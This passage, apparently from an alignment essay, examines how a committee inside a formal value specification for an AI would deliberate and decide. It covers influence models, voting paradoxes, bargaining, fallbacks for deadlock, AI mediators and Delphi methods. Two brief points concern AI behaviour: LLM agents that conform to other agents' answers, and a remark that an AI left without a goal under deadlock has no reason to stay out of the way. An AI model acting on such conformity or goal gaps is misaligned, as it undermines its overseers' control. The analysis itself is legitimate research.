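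$$s = 0.8s + 0.5(1-s), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad s = \tfrac{5}{7} \approx 0.714.$$

More generally, if Ann gives the others a total weight of $a$ and each of them gives her $b$, her share is $b/(a+b)$. Even if Ben and Chloe had no special respect for her and weighted all three members equally, with $b = 1/3$, Ann would still end up with 62.5%, because she gives the others so little weight. A designer who worries about domination should therefore look at how much each candidate updates as well as how impressive they are.

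Domination can waste the other members' judgment. If all three members have independent errors of the same size, this consensus is only as accurate as a plain average of about 1.8 judges, rather than three. But the weights would be exactly right if Ann's error variance were a fifth of each colleague's. Some people deserve to dominate a discussion, and the model doesn't specify whether Ann is one of them.

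Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson worked out when this kind of averaging leads a large crowd to the truth, in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2010). If everyone starts with the truth plus an independent error that averages to zero, then as the crowd grows, the consensus approaches the truth if and only if the most influential member's share shrinks to zero. Adding people doesn't guarantee that, because the formula for Ann's share doesn't contain the number of colleagues. If a hundred people defer to her as Ben and Chloe do, and she gives them as little weight in total, she still supplies 71% of the result. The condition also doesn't address errors that people share.

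Goyal and colleagues point out that many models of this type can't explain why participants change places and don't account for the quality of what people say. In DeGroot's model, for example, Ann would have the same influence even if she never gave a reason for anything.

### A thousand years in the same room

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who went home afterwards. Fishkin and colleagues mention that some effects of the Dallas weekend faded, though others lasted. Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy* reports that participants' votes a year later overwhelmingly matched the policy views they had formed by the end of the weekend. By contrast, a committee inside a formal value specification has no retiring members and may stay together for longer than any human institution has existed.

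DeGroot's model suggests that time alone can change who wins. Suppose one member never updates at all, and her colleagues find her tiresome and give her opinion a weight of only 0.01. After a year of weekly meetings they have moved 41% of the way to her view. After ten years they have moved more than 99% of the way. In a weekend she would have been a nuisance. (If her colleagues stop updating too, the likely result is deadlock, in which the committee produces no output under its decision rule.)

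Isolation also removes the people who might notice a group's judgment becoming distorted. Sunstein (2009) argues that once a group has separated itself, it can discredit what outsiders know and believe, and then nothing interrupts its polarization as the members keep talking. His example is terrorist networks. The committee is better placed because it has a library and an enormous computer, but no living outsider will come in to question what it is doing.

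The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong fears that under indirect normativity, social pressures may go bad, or people may become "very twisted" in their ideal surroundings in ways nobody can yet predict. One reply was that the people inside can worry about this too. They could quarantine part of the process, study it from outside, and fix any failure they saw coming. Armstrong doubted that other people would necessarily think of the problems he had thought of, or do so before they had altered themselves. To him, this seemed to require a huge number of different people, but he saw that a larger group makes the scheme more likely to fail through social dynamics unless somebody designs it carefully beforehand.

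Armstrong's opponent asked why we should be better able to solve such problems now than the wiser people inside would be later. Armstrong answered that we understand the pressures on ourselves much better than the pressures on them, and agree more with our own values. This is a fair reason to plan for the pressures we can identify, but it doesn't address the unidentified ones he feared.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on these questions, suspected that people's moral views depend heavily on their status games. He raised this with June Ku, whose proposal has an AI work out from a person's brain the standards by which that person judges good reasoning, and then follow only those standards. Ku replied that status games are no problem for her design, because it traces correct reasoning and leaves out the distortions. She thought they were much more of a problem for Christiano's design, which simulates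 the entire person, biases included. In her view, nobody could be sure whether the simulated people were getting wiser, stagnating in their blind spots or slowly going mad. She compared clever safeguards to the epicycles of old astronomy.

Ku's criticism applies even more strongly to a committee. If five people see only each other for centuries, each can gain standing only from the other four. If the group admires severity, they may compete to be severe. But her alternative needs a way to separate correct reasoning from bias inside a brain. A person who wants to be respected may endorse that wish on reflection, and then it is unclear whether the wish is a distortion or part of what the AI should be faithful to.

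Leake's one-day intervals address the problem differently. Each day begins with the same people in the same state, so a grudge can't last for centuries unless someone writes it into the notes. But if Ben was in awe of Ann when the original day began, he will start every day in awe of her.

### What the designers can do about it

Recording what each member thinks before anyone speaks is as useful for a committee as for copies, and keeping the record private removes the advantage of going first. The record may also anchor members to their original opinions. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen extended DeGroot's model to people who keep some attachment to their original opinions, which lets disagreement persist. If the tiresome member's colleagues give their original opinions a tenth of the weight in every round, they end up only 8% of the way to her view, however long the meetings go on. But they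 would also stop at 8% if she were right, so it would be better to reread the original judgments as a check than to give them a fixed weight.

Secret ballots are unusually easy to arrange here, because the mathematical definition can take a member's ballot as input without revealing it to the other members. They protect members who privately disagree but are afraid to say so. They help less when the discussion has already changed members' private views, as the anonymous answers in Colorado show. Secrecy is also limited in a group of five who have known each other for three hundred years, since they will have a good idea who cast a dissenting vote.

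The Dallas experiment supports using balanced materials, but it tested them only as part of a package. Balancing materials requires knowing both sides of a question, and in Dallas an advisory committee of people with different views did this work. The designers can do the same for questions they foresee, but the deliberating committee will have to write its own briefing for a question that first comes up in year 400. Equal space also won't remove a rhetorical advantage, since jurors who heard equally many arguments for high and low awards might still choose high ones.

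A moderator can at least make sure the quiet members speak. In Dallas, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. The platform used for the events that Goyal and colleagues studied has no human moderator. It displays a queue of speakers, gives each one up to 45 seconds and lets the group vote to move on. Earlier research found that online discussions could match in-person meetings for satisfaction and fair speaking turns. Software like this is simple to specify and has no opinions. But members who speak for equal time can still have unequal influence. Ann could supply 71% of the consensus while speaking for exactly a third of the meeting.

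Keeping a full transcript would also help. Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, recorded who said what in each group at a national event, how good each argument was and whom it addressed. Ben could use a similar record to check whether he had changed his mind after a good argument or only after Ann sighed.

### Letting an AI mediate

A more ambitious option is to have an AI draft what the group can agree on. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024. Participants write down their opinions, then one language model drafts several group statements and another predicts how strongly the participants would endorse each one. Participants criticize the winning statement, and the system revises it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that the evaluations involved more than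 5,700 people, that over 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and that groups were less polarized afterwards. The system also included dissenting views in its statements instead of reflecting only the majority's.

A mediator like this has no status to defend and can read everyone's opinion at once, so nobody has to speak first. But it searches for wording that people will endorse, and people can endorse a vague statement because it hides their disagreement. Zaghouani reports that critics argued in 2025 that optimizing for agreement conflicts with the purpose of deliberation, and that people must be able to trace and contest how a summary represents them. His own design, which he has not yet tested, would link each clause of a draft to the contributions behind it, require a line that names the unresolved conflicts, and leave final approval to humans.

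Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, used AI to help people understand each other without pushing them to agree. Their system interviews participants aloud about their lives and their views on policies such as the minimum wage. Others can then explore a display of everyone's views and listen to the experiences behind them. In a randomized experiment with 181 people, those who used the display found the process more legitimate, trusted it more and understood other people's perspectives better, even though every decision they saw went against their own stated preference. The display didn't consistently make them more eager to talk to the other side.

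This might keep Ann and Ben on good terms for longer. But a display that reconciles people to decisions they oppose would presumably also reconcile them to bad ones, which is slightly worrying because a committee sometimes needs a member who remains dissatisfied.

If a formal value specification includes an AI mediator, the designers have to define it exactly, along with everything else, and it will influence every conclusion the group reaches. A mediator that is good at predicting what members will endorse is also good at finding arguments they can't resist. If the members want a mediator, they could instead build one themselves on their computer once they have agreed on its purpose.

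### Rehearsing with language models

Nobody can run a committee for a thousand years, so designers may want to simulate one with language models. The results so far give reason for caution about the models as much as about committees. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, found that models conform to other agents' answers on reasoning problems, and that how much they conform depends on the size of the majority and the length of the interaction. Zaghouani cites a benchmark in which choosing the best of several separate answers beat the best deliberation procedure by a factor of six.

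Conformity among AI agents may have different causes than conformity among people. An agent has no career or social relationships to protect. When it follows the majority, it may be continuing a text in which most speakers have said the same thing. A secret ballot that would let a timid person disagree might therefore have no effect on an agent, or might work for an unrelated reason.

Polarization is even harder to rehearse. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang and colleagues (2024) gave agents different starting opinions on questions with a known answer and let them talk. Whatever their roles, the agents tended to converge on what scientists believe. They split into lasting factions only when the researchers told them to favor information that fit their existing views. Five such agents are more like Ann playing five roles than like a committee. A designer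 who rehearsed with them would see characters with very different convictions accept the evidence within a few exchanges, and might conclude that the real Ben and Chloe need no precautions.

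## Turning disagreement into one answer: voting, bargaining and deadlock

A real committee that can't agree can adjourn without a report. A formal value specification has to return something however the deliberation ends. If $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are the members' final views, the designers need a decision rule

$$f(v_1, \dots, v_n) = \text{one output}$$

that covers every combination of views, including the absurd ones. They also need a fallback in case the members are still arguing when time runs out.

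The AI acts on an estimate of how the deliberation would end, so even unlikely endings can affect what it does. If it estimates a 30% chance of deadlock, the fallback gets 30% of the weight in its decisions, even if the members would have agreed within a week.

### Three drafts and no winner

Suppose Ann, Ben and Chloe have three drafts of the AI's goal. One gives priority to people alive today, one to people in the far future and one to insects.

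| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | The living | The future | Insects |
| Ben | Insects | The living | The future |
| Chloe | The future | Insects | The living |

Ann and Ben prefer the living to the future, Ann and Chloe prefer the future to insects, and Ben and Chloe prefer insects to the living. Every draft therefore loses to another by two votes to one. If the members vote on two drafts and then put the winner against the third, the draft that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the voting order picks the result.

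A more elaborate count doesn't help. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend the Borda rule for combining moral theories that only rank the options. With three options, it gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so each draft here gets three points. Because the three drafts are in the same position, no rule that treats all members alike and all drafts alike can pick a winner, and something outside the members' rankings has to break the tie.

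If every ranking were equally likely, majority voting among three members with three options would produce a cycle 12 times in 216, or about 6% of the time. Cycles can't occur if the options lie on a line and each member prefers whatever is closer to their own ideal. For example, if the members only have to decide how much weight an insect should get, the median member's ideal beats every other proposal. Complete goals for an AI can rarely be arranged on a line like this.

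The designers also have to decide how many issues the members should settle in one vote. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, point out that separate votes can result in A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and can produce a series of decisions worse by everyone's standards than some other series. A single vote on everything avoids these problems, but Newberry and Ord consider it intractable for a person making everyday choices. A committee with unlimited computing power might manage it, though the AI would still have to predict the result.

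### Majorities that contradict each other

Majority voting can also fail when every question has only two answers. Suppose the members agree that the AI should protect insects if and only if both insects can suffer and all suffering matters.

| | Can insects suffer? | Does all suffering matter? | Should the AI protect insects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | No | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chloe | Yes | No | No |
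| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but majority votes accept both premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. It generalizes a paradox that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found in courts with several judges.

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, gives a more extreme case. Three workers who own their company will give up a pay raise to buy safety equipment if the danger is serious, the equipment works and they can bear the loss. Each worker doubts a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But a majority accepts each claim. A chairperson who held a vote on each claim and drew the conclusion that follows from the results would commit the company to a sacrifice that all three workers oppose.

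The group can vote on the premises and accept what follows, or vote on the conclusion and tolerate the inconsistency. It can also keep the vote on the conclusion and overrule the majority on one of the premises. Pettit concludes, from work with Christian List, that a group can follow its members' views on every question or ensure that its own views are consistent, but it can't be certain of doing both.

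List and Pettit proved a general version. No decision rule can meet all four of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of consistent individual views.
- It always returns a complete and consistent set of group views.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It settles each question using only the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

One reply is that people who have deliberated rarely meet these conditions. The designers chose the members partly because they would work well together. Members defer to whoever knows most about a subject, and give way on one question to get what they want on another. Discussion can also arrange their views in a way that prevents the problem. If the members can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other, the member in the middle is always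 in the majority. The group's views then match hers, so they are consistent if hers are.

This reply makes contradictions less worrying in practice, but the specification still has to cover cases where deliberation doesn't produce such an order. The last condition is the easiest for designers to drop. Members can vote on complete drafts, each internally consistent, instead of on single questions. This rules out contradictions but brings back the risk of a cycle.

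Voting on the premises is sometimes more accurate than voting on the conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two premises are both true and that each of three members judges each premise correctly with probability 0.7, independently. The group then reaches the true conclusion 61% of the time by voting on the premises, compared with 49% by voting on the conclusion. But if one premise is false, the group reaches the false conclusion 17% of the time by voting on the premises, compared with 11% by voting on the conclusion. Voting on the premises therefore suits questions where missing a truth is worse than accepting a falsehood.

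A committee that never discusses its reasons can still run into the dilemma. Pettit notes that earlier majority decisions will eventually imply an answer to a new question, and the majority may reject that answer. This will happen often to a group that deliberates for centuries, and to a team in Leake's chain of days, whose notes record the previous day's majority decisions as settled.

### How many members must agree

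Suppose each member independently accepts a proposal with probability 0.8. The threshold makes a large difference to how often it passes.

| Members | Majority | At least two thirds | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

A higher threshold protects minorities and makes cycles less likely. In a cycle among three drafts, each committee member can support at most two of the three comparisons, so the average support is at most two thirds. A rule that requires more than two thirds therefore can't produce such a cycle. But it will often leave all three drafts unapproved, so the committee will need its fallback more.

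A patient committee can sometimes reach unanimity. If each new proposal has an independent 33% chance of satisfying all five members, the committee will need about three attempts on average. But the attempts aren't independent if one member rejects every draft for the same reason, and a draft that everybody can sign may be too vague to use. Pettit sets unanimity aside because requiring it would leave groups unable to agree on many pressing questions.

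Copies reach unanimity much more easily. If they share one answer on 80% of questions and judge independently on the rest, as in the earlier example, twelve copies of Ann all accept a proposal 65% of the time. Their agreement is still weak evidence that the proposal is good.

### Why a unanimity rule can backfire

A unanimity rule can fail to keep out bad proposals when members vote strategically. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer 1998) models strategic voting in juries and shows that requiring unanimity can make a jury likely both to convict the innocent and to acquit the guilty. A larger jury can even be more likely to convict an innocent person than a smaller one.

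The same reasoning applies to a committee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proposal needs the votes of all five members, that it is equally likely to be good or bad, and that adopting a bad proposal is as serious an error as rejecting a good one. Each member has private evidence that points the right way with probability 0.8. If they all follow their evidence, the committee adopts only 0.03% of bad proposals but rejects 67% of good ones.

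Suppose Ben's evidence points to no. His vote makes a difference only if the other four vote yes. If they are voting according to their evidence, four pieces of evidence then favor the proposal and only his opposes it, so the odds are 64 to 1 that it is good. He should therefore vote yes despite his own evidence. But the others can reason in the same way, and the more they do, the less he can learn from their yes votes. When members whose evidence points to no vote yes 56% of the time, each of them has equal reason to vote yes or no.

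| Five members | Adopt a bad proposal | Reject a good proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, all follow their evidence | 0.03% | 67% |
| Unanimity, strategic voting | 11% | 37% |
| Simple majority | 6% | 6% |

With twelve strategic members, the chance of adopting a bad proposal under unanimity rises to 14%. This chance doesn't approach zero as the jury grows, a finding that *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls the "Jury Paradox".

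*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) replied that real juries can talk and can end in a mistrial. The 1997 version identified general conditions under which either feature makes honest voting a stable strategy, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. Members who share their evidence no longer have to guess it from each other's votes, but they need a reason to be honest, and five people with different values may each have something to hide. Feddersen said in an interview for *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002) that unanimity doesn't seem to encourage discussion as well as some people have thought.

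Unanimity therefore looks more defensible if a split vote sends the members back to talk than if it counts as a rejection.

### Putting utilities on one scale

Votes ignore how strongly people feel. If Ann slightly prefers one draft and Ben finds it appalling, the designers may want to average their utility functions. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, but the size of the numbers is arbitrary. If $u$ describes Ben's preferences, then so does

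$$u' = ku + c \qquad (k > 0).$$

Multiplying all of Ben's numbers by 1,000 doesn't change his preferences, but it gives him control of the average. Averaging therefore requires a common scale, which can't be derived from the members' choices.

Range normalization sets each member's worst option to 0 and best to 1. Variance normalization instead subtracts the member's average utility and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the utilities spread:

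$$u_{\text{range}} = \frac{u - u_{\min}}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}, \qquad u_{\text{variance}} = \frac{u - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a version of range normalization for moral theories, arguing that it treats competing theories fairly. MacAskill and colleagues quote the economist Amartya Sen's objection that other scales are just as symmetrical, such as one that sets the worst option to 0 and the sum of all the utilities to 1. They argue for variance normalization instead. A member who finds every option equally good does not affect how an average ranks the options, so MacAskill and colleagues measure a member's influence by the distance between that member's utilities and complete indifference. With a fixed list of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the member's utilities, so giving all members the same standard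 deviation gives them an equal say.

The choice between range and variance normalization can change the winner. Suppose there are ten drafts. Ann finds five acceptable and five unacceptable, and makes no further distinctions. Ben has one favorite, one he detests and eight he rates halfway between. Ann finds Ben's favorite unacceptable. On the range scale, his favorite scores $0 + 1 = 1$, and a draft that Ann accepts and Ben rates halfway scores $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$. On the variance scale, his favorite scores $-1 + 2.24 = 1.24$ and the other draft scores $1 + 0 = 1$, so his favorite wins. Range normalization gives more influence to people who sort all the options into two groups, which is one of MacAskill and colleagues' main complaints about it.

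Both methods also depend on what is on the list. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes a philanthropist who is unsure whether all sentient animals count (Ben's view here) or only humans (Ann's).

| Grant application | Ben (all animals count) | Ann (only humans count) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
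| Eradicating a disease of humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Eradicating the disease wins under either normalization if the rat experiment is left off the list. Adding the experiment makes the cash transfers win, because Ben's very low score for it widens his range, and normalizing then shrinks the differences between his other scores. Ann prefers the cash transfers, so she has a reason to submit the experiment even though she doesn't want it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that one can normalize using only the options that no alternative beats for everyone, which would exclude the experiment.

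Members can also lie about their utilities. If members grade each option from 0 to 1, Ann can give a 0 to everything she mildly dislikes. She has less to gain from exaggerating if the specification uses the median grade instead of the average. Copies of one person who have just separated share the same scale and have little reason to lie, so averaging their utilities makes much more sense.

### Bargaining

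Bargaining theory needs no common scale. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the option that maximizes the product of the members' gains over what they would get without an agreement. For two members, this means maximizing

$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2),$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the utilities they get at deadlock. If Ben multiplies all his numbers by 1,000, every product becomes 1,000 times larger and the same option wins.

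The numbers $d_1$ and $d_2$ have a large effect on the result. Suppose Ann and Ben divide one unit, each valuing only their own share, and deadlock leaves Ann with 0.2 and Ben with 0. If Ann gets $x$, the product is $(x - 0.2)(1 - x)$, which is largest at $x = 0.6$. Each of them gains 0.4 compared with deadlock. As long as deadlock would leave part of the unit to bargain over, Ann's share is

$$x = \frac{1 + d_1 - d_2}{2}.$$

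If the fallback gives both people 0, each gets half. Every 0.1 added to Ann's fallback raises her share by 0.05, even if the committee never uses the fallback.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find it unclear what the deadlock point should be when the bargainers are moral theories inside one person's head, since nothing in particular happens if the theories fail to agree. They consider using the worst outcome for each theory, a lottery over which theory decides, or doing nothing. In a formal value specification, the designers write down what happens at deadlock, and their choice unavoidably affects how much bargaining power each party has.

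Bargaining also works better when members settle several issues together. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, one party cares a little about the first of two choices and a great deal about the second, and the other has the opposite priorities. If they settle each choice separately, Nash's rule results in a coin toss for each, and both parties expect a utility of 0. If they settle the choices together, each gives way on the choice it cares less about, and both get 9 out of a possible 10.

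The result of Nash's rule depends heavily on how someone happens to divide up the decisions, and it shouldn't. The rule can also rank dividing a charity budget and tossing a coin for all of it as equally good, though many people would not. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that, for moral uncertainty, Nash's rule is inferior to at least one way of adding up utilities. Their conclusion matters more for copies playing roles than for a committee, whose members are real bargainers with different aims.

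Members who can't agree might also divide the AI's resources, so that each of five members directs a fifth. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, say that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars roughly in proportion to their confidence in the moral theories that recommend each cause. Dividing resources would not settle disagreements about a shared rule, such as whether anyone may create suffering minds.

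### A parliament that expects a lottery

Under a plain majority rule, a bloc with 51% of the votes has no reason to give the other 49% anything. The moral parliament deals with this by changing what the delegates believe about the vote. *Moral uncertainty towards a solution* (Bostrom 2009) sketches a version in which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote in the belief that each proposal's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, when in fact the proposal with the most votes always wins.

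Suppose one bloc has 60% of the votes and another has 40%. Each values its own draft at 1, the other's at 0 and a compromise at 0.7. Under majority rule, the larger bloc refuses the compromise because it can get 1. If a lottery weighted by vote share picks the draft instead, the larger bloc expects 0.6 and the smaller expects 0.4, so both prefer the compromise. Small groups can also trade. In Bostrom's example, someone who gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism lives mostly selfishly but donates some income to research on existential risks.

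Newberry and Ord developed this into proportional chances voting. They apply it to a diner, Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and slightly prefer the pie, 30 also care about pigs, 10 care about both pigs and clams, and 20 think eating pork is always wrong. If each delegate voted for what their theory permits, the linguine would win with 50 votes. But 60 delegates strongly oppose the pie, 10 strongly oppose the linguine and nobody strongly opposes the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect them to settle on the curry.

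They admit that a real parliament would soon notice the deception, but stipulate that their imaginary delegates don't. Designers can't do that so easily with Ann, Ben and Chloe, who are models of real people with a library and an enormous computer. If the members work out that the largest bloc always wins, that bloc will stop compromising. The designers could hold a genuine lottery instead, perhaps using the digits of a number the members can't compute beforehand. They would then have to accept that a draft with a fifth of the votes would sometimes win.

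### Members who want to do harm

Delegates who expect a lottery can also give power to the wrong people. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, argues this against a proposal to use a moral parliament for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which would act where people's idealized wishes agree. He imagines a few fanatics who sincerely want everyone else to suffer as much as possible. Because the delegates negotiate as if any vote might win, the majority agrees to a guaranteed lesser punishment to avoid a small chance of the maximum punishment the fanatics vote for.

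The same thing can happen in a committee of five. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deadlock lets a randomly chosen member decide. Four members want roughly the same good outcome, worth 1 to each of them. The fifth would impose an outcome worth −100 to each of the others. If nobody compromises, each of the four expects

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-100) = -19.2.$$

They would rationally accept a certain outcome worth −19 to avoid this. A member who simply wanted everything for himself would have far less power, since the worst he could do is leave the others with nothing. The fanatic profits because he can do much more harm than the others can do good, and he gets more power by thinking of something worse. (One reader suggested that the problem would be clearer with five people, a cake and a spanking.)

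Cederborg notes that removing the lottery altogether would let a narrow majority do anything to everyone else. He instead proposes ignoring a preference about a particular person, such as "Steve", unless it shows concern for Steve's well-being or Steve approves of counting it. The fanatics could then no longer threaten Steve with punishment. Cederborg claims that this works on almost any common-sense reading of the terms, but the boundary could be hard to draw. For example, a wish to imprison a murderer is also a preference about a particular person, who may not approve of counting it.

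Cederborg concludes more broadly that any AI that does what a group wants is dangerous to individuals, because individuals have no meaningful control over which preferences about them the AI adopts. His example doesn't show this for every such AI, because it depends on a fallback that lets somebody carry out the threat. Still, the narrower objection is enough to rule out an unrestricted lottery when members' values differ. Designers can screen five candidates for cruelty more easily than eight billion people, but they can't rule out that one of the five will become cruel during a thousand years of reflection.

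The reader who mentioned the spanking doubted that a real superintelligence's final values would be as easy to analyze as those of Cederborg's parliament. If they aren't, such extortion might be harder to predict, but that is no reason to write a fallback that encourages it.

### Choosing a fallback

Any fallback needs a precise trigger. The designers can set a limit, such as a thousand years of the members' time, and apply the fallback if no draft has passed by then. "The members can't agree" is too vague a trigger, because members who disagree now might agree later.

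If the fallback for deadlock is no action, that can mean either a constant score or a goal of remaining passive. With a constant score, such as 0.5 whatever the AI does, deadlock gives the AI no reason to prefer one action to another. As long as the AI can't affect the chance of deadlock, it will act as if the committee had agreed. If deadlock becomes certain, the AI has no goal at all, so it has no reason to stay out of the way. With a goal of remaining passive, an uncertain AI would have to weigh passivity against the members' possible conclusions, which again requires a common scale. Passivity also favors members who like the world as it is, because they can hold out longer than someone who thinks every year of delay causes deaths.

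A final vote after the time limit guarantees an answer if it has a tie-breaking rule. But because the members know from the start that the vote is coming, three of the five who already agree can wait for it and ignore the other two. The vote suits questions of fact better, because members who only want the right answer have little to gain from waiting. The jury theorem also offers some support for majority voting on those questions.

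Letting a random member decide treats everyone equally and always works, apart from the danger Cederborg describes. Salamanca analyzes a milder version in which the chosen member's decision must leave the others willing to take part (their participation constraints). This would remove much of the threat a fanatic poses if the others would do reasonably well without an agreement, but it protects them very little if having no agreement is already terrible for them.

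If one named person decides whenever the committee deadlocks, the result depends on whether that person is a member. If Ann is that person, then in the example of dividing one unit, she gets all of it at deadlock, so she has no reason to offer Ben anything and the other members are in effect her advisers. An outsider who takes no part in the discussion is better, especially if the members are unsure what the outsider would decide, because then none of them can count on gaining from deadlock. However, the designers must specify another person, and the final answer may come from someone who heard none of the arguments.

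A simple arrangement is probably good enough for copies of Ann. They can take the median for numbers and a majority vote for other questions, with a randomly chosen copy as the fallback. Pooling more copies would add little accuracy, and one copy is unlikely to want to torment the rest. Naming one copy in advance would work about as well if they all start with the same information.

A committee needs more protection. One reasonable design is to have five members bargain over complete drafts and require four votes to adopt one, so that a single faulty or hostile member can't block everything. If they reach the time limit, they could hold a majority vote among the drafts that every member considers at least as good as no action. A hostile member could still block every decent draft by claiming it is worse than no action, so the designers might let four members overrule the fifth about which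 drafts qualify. If no draft qualifies, the specification can return the constant score. These rules don't help if four members come to want something terrible, and they give people outside the committee no vote.

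## Mixed arrangements: isolated members, parallel groups and a founder who recruits

A committee needs thresholds, deadlines and a fallback largely because its members share one room until they finish. Designers can avoid some of these rules by giving each member a separate room, running several committees in parallel, or starting with one person who decides whom to invite.

### Five separate rooms

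Suppose Ann, Ben, Chloe and two colleagues each get a library, a computer and a thousand years, and never learn what the others think. The specification then combines their five final views. Psychologists call this a nominal group, meaning a group in name only. Its members can't dominate one another or become polarized through discussion. Their isolation is complete because a mathematical definition contains only the communication channels its designers put there.

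Much of the evidence on nominal groups comes from brainstorming. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, reviewed 22 experiments that compared people thinking up ideas together with the same number of people working alone and pooling their lists. Those working alone did better in 18 of the experiments. The other four, all with groups of two, showed no difference. Diehl and Stroebe attributed most of the loss to turn-taking, because members forget or drop their ideas while they wait to speak.

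Taking turns does very little harm if everyone has a notebook and a thousand years to deliberate. Thinking up ideas also differs from judging them. So these results are a good reason to have members list possibilities alone first, but not to keep them apart until the end.

Isolation does the most harm when the members hold different parts of an argument. Suppose Ben establishes in his room that bees feel pain, but he still thinks that pain in such simple animals doesn't matter. Chloe works out in hers that pain matters equally in any animal, but she still thinks that insects feel none. The other three have found neither argument, and all five conclude that the AI can ignore insects. If Ben and Chloe had each sent the others a letter explaining their argument, they would have changed each other's minds, and probably everyone else's. No decision rule can make up for this, because five votes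 to ignore insects don't record the reasons behind them. Voting on the premises wouldn't help either, since each premise has only one supporter.

Each member also faces all the risks of deliberating alone. If Ann drifts into a strange view over several centuries, the others can outvote her but can't ask her how she came to it. And after a thousand years apart, the five may use the same words for different things, which would make their conclusions harder to combine.

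### Letters instead of meetings

The Delphi method is a compromise between isolation and open discussion. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s to collect forecasts from experts.

1. Each member answers privately.
2. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers, sometimes with the reasons, but without names.
3. Each member may revise their answer, again in private.
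4. After a few rounds, the coordinator takes the average or the median.

*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews the experiments on Delphi. Delphi was more accurate than simply averaging separate answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two and equal in two. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, less accurate in one and equal in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that it does better than other structured procedures.

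A later comparison found smaller differences. Graefe and Armstrong (2011), in *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets on an Estimation Task*, had 227 people estimate percentages for ten factual questions. The four methods did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Delphi did as well as face-to-face meetings on eight questions and better on two. But the study didn't test tasks that depend on members knowing different things, where a meeting should help most.

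Delphi can only improve on the first round if the right people change their minds. Suppose the correct answer is 100. Three well-informed members answer 90, 100 and 110, while two guessers answer 160 and 190. The average is 130 and the median is 110. If the guessers know they are guessing and move halfway to the median, the average falls to 117. If the guessers are stubborn and the informed members move halfway instead, the average rises to 133. Anonymity removes some bad reasons for changing one's mind, such as Ann's reputation, but also hides some good ones, such as Ben's forty years of studying bees.

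For questions of value, members should get each other's reasons as well as the numbers. Ann can learn from a median that her view of beetles is unusual, but not whether it is wrong. A human coordinator who summarized the reasons would have a lot of influence, so it is safer to use a simple program that forwards every text in full and in random order. This would be slow for living experts, but the extra time doesn't matter for hypothetical ones.

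The method also suits Leake's one-day intervals. Each round can take place on a new day, when every member opens a file containing all five previous answers. Chloe may still recognize Ann's prose, but the two won't have had three hundred years together in which to grow irritated with each other.

### Several small committees

Members can also talk freely within small groups that have no contact with each other. *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2018) tested this on a live audience of 5,180 people. They answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone, then by consensus in groups of five, and finally with revised individual answers.

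The average of the groups' answers was substantially more accurate than the average of the first individual answers. The combined answers of four groups, twenty people in total, were more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. Almost all the error left in an average of thousands of separate answers is error that people share, so the small groups must have reduced some of it. One plausible explanation is that someone who remembers roughly how tall a building's floors are can correct four people who were guessing.

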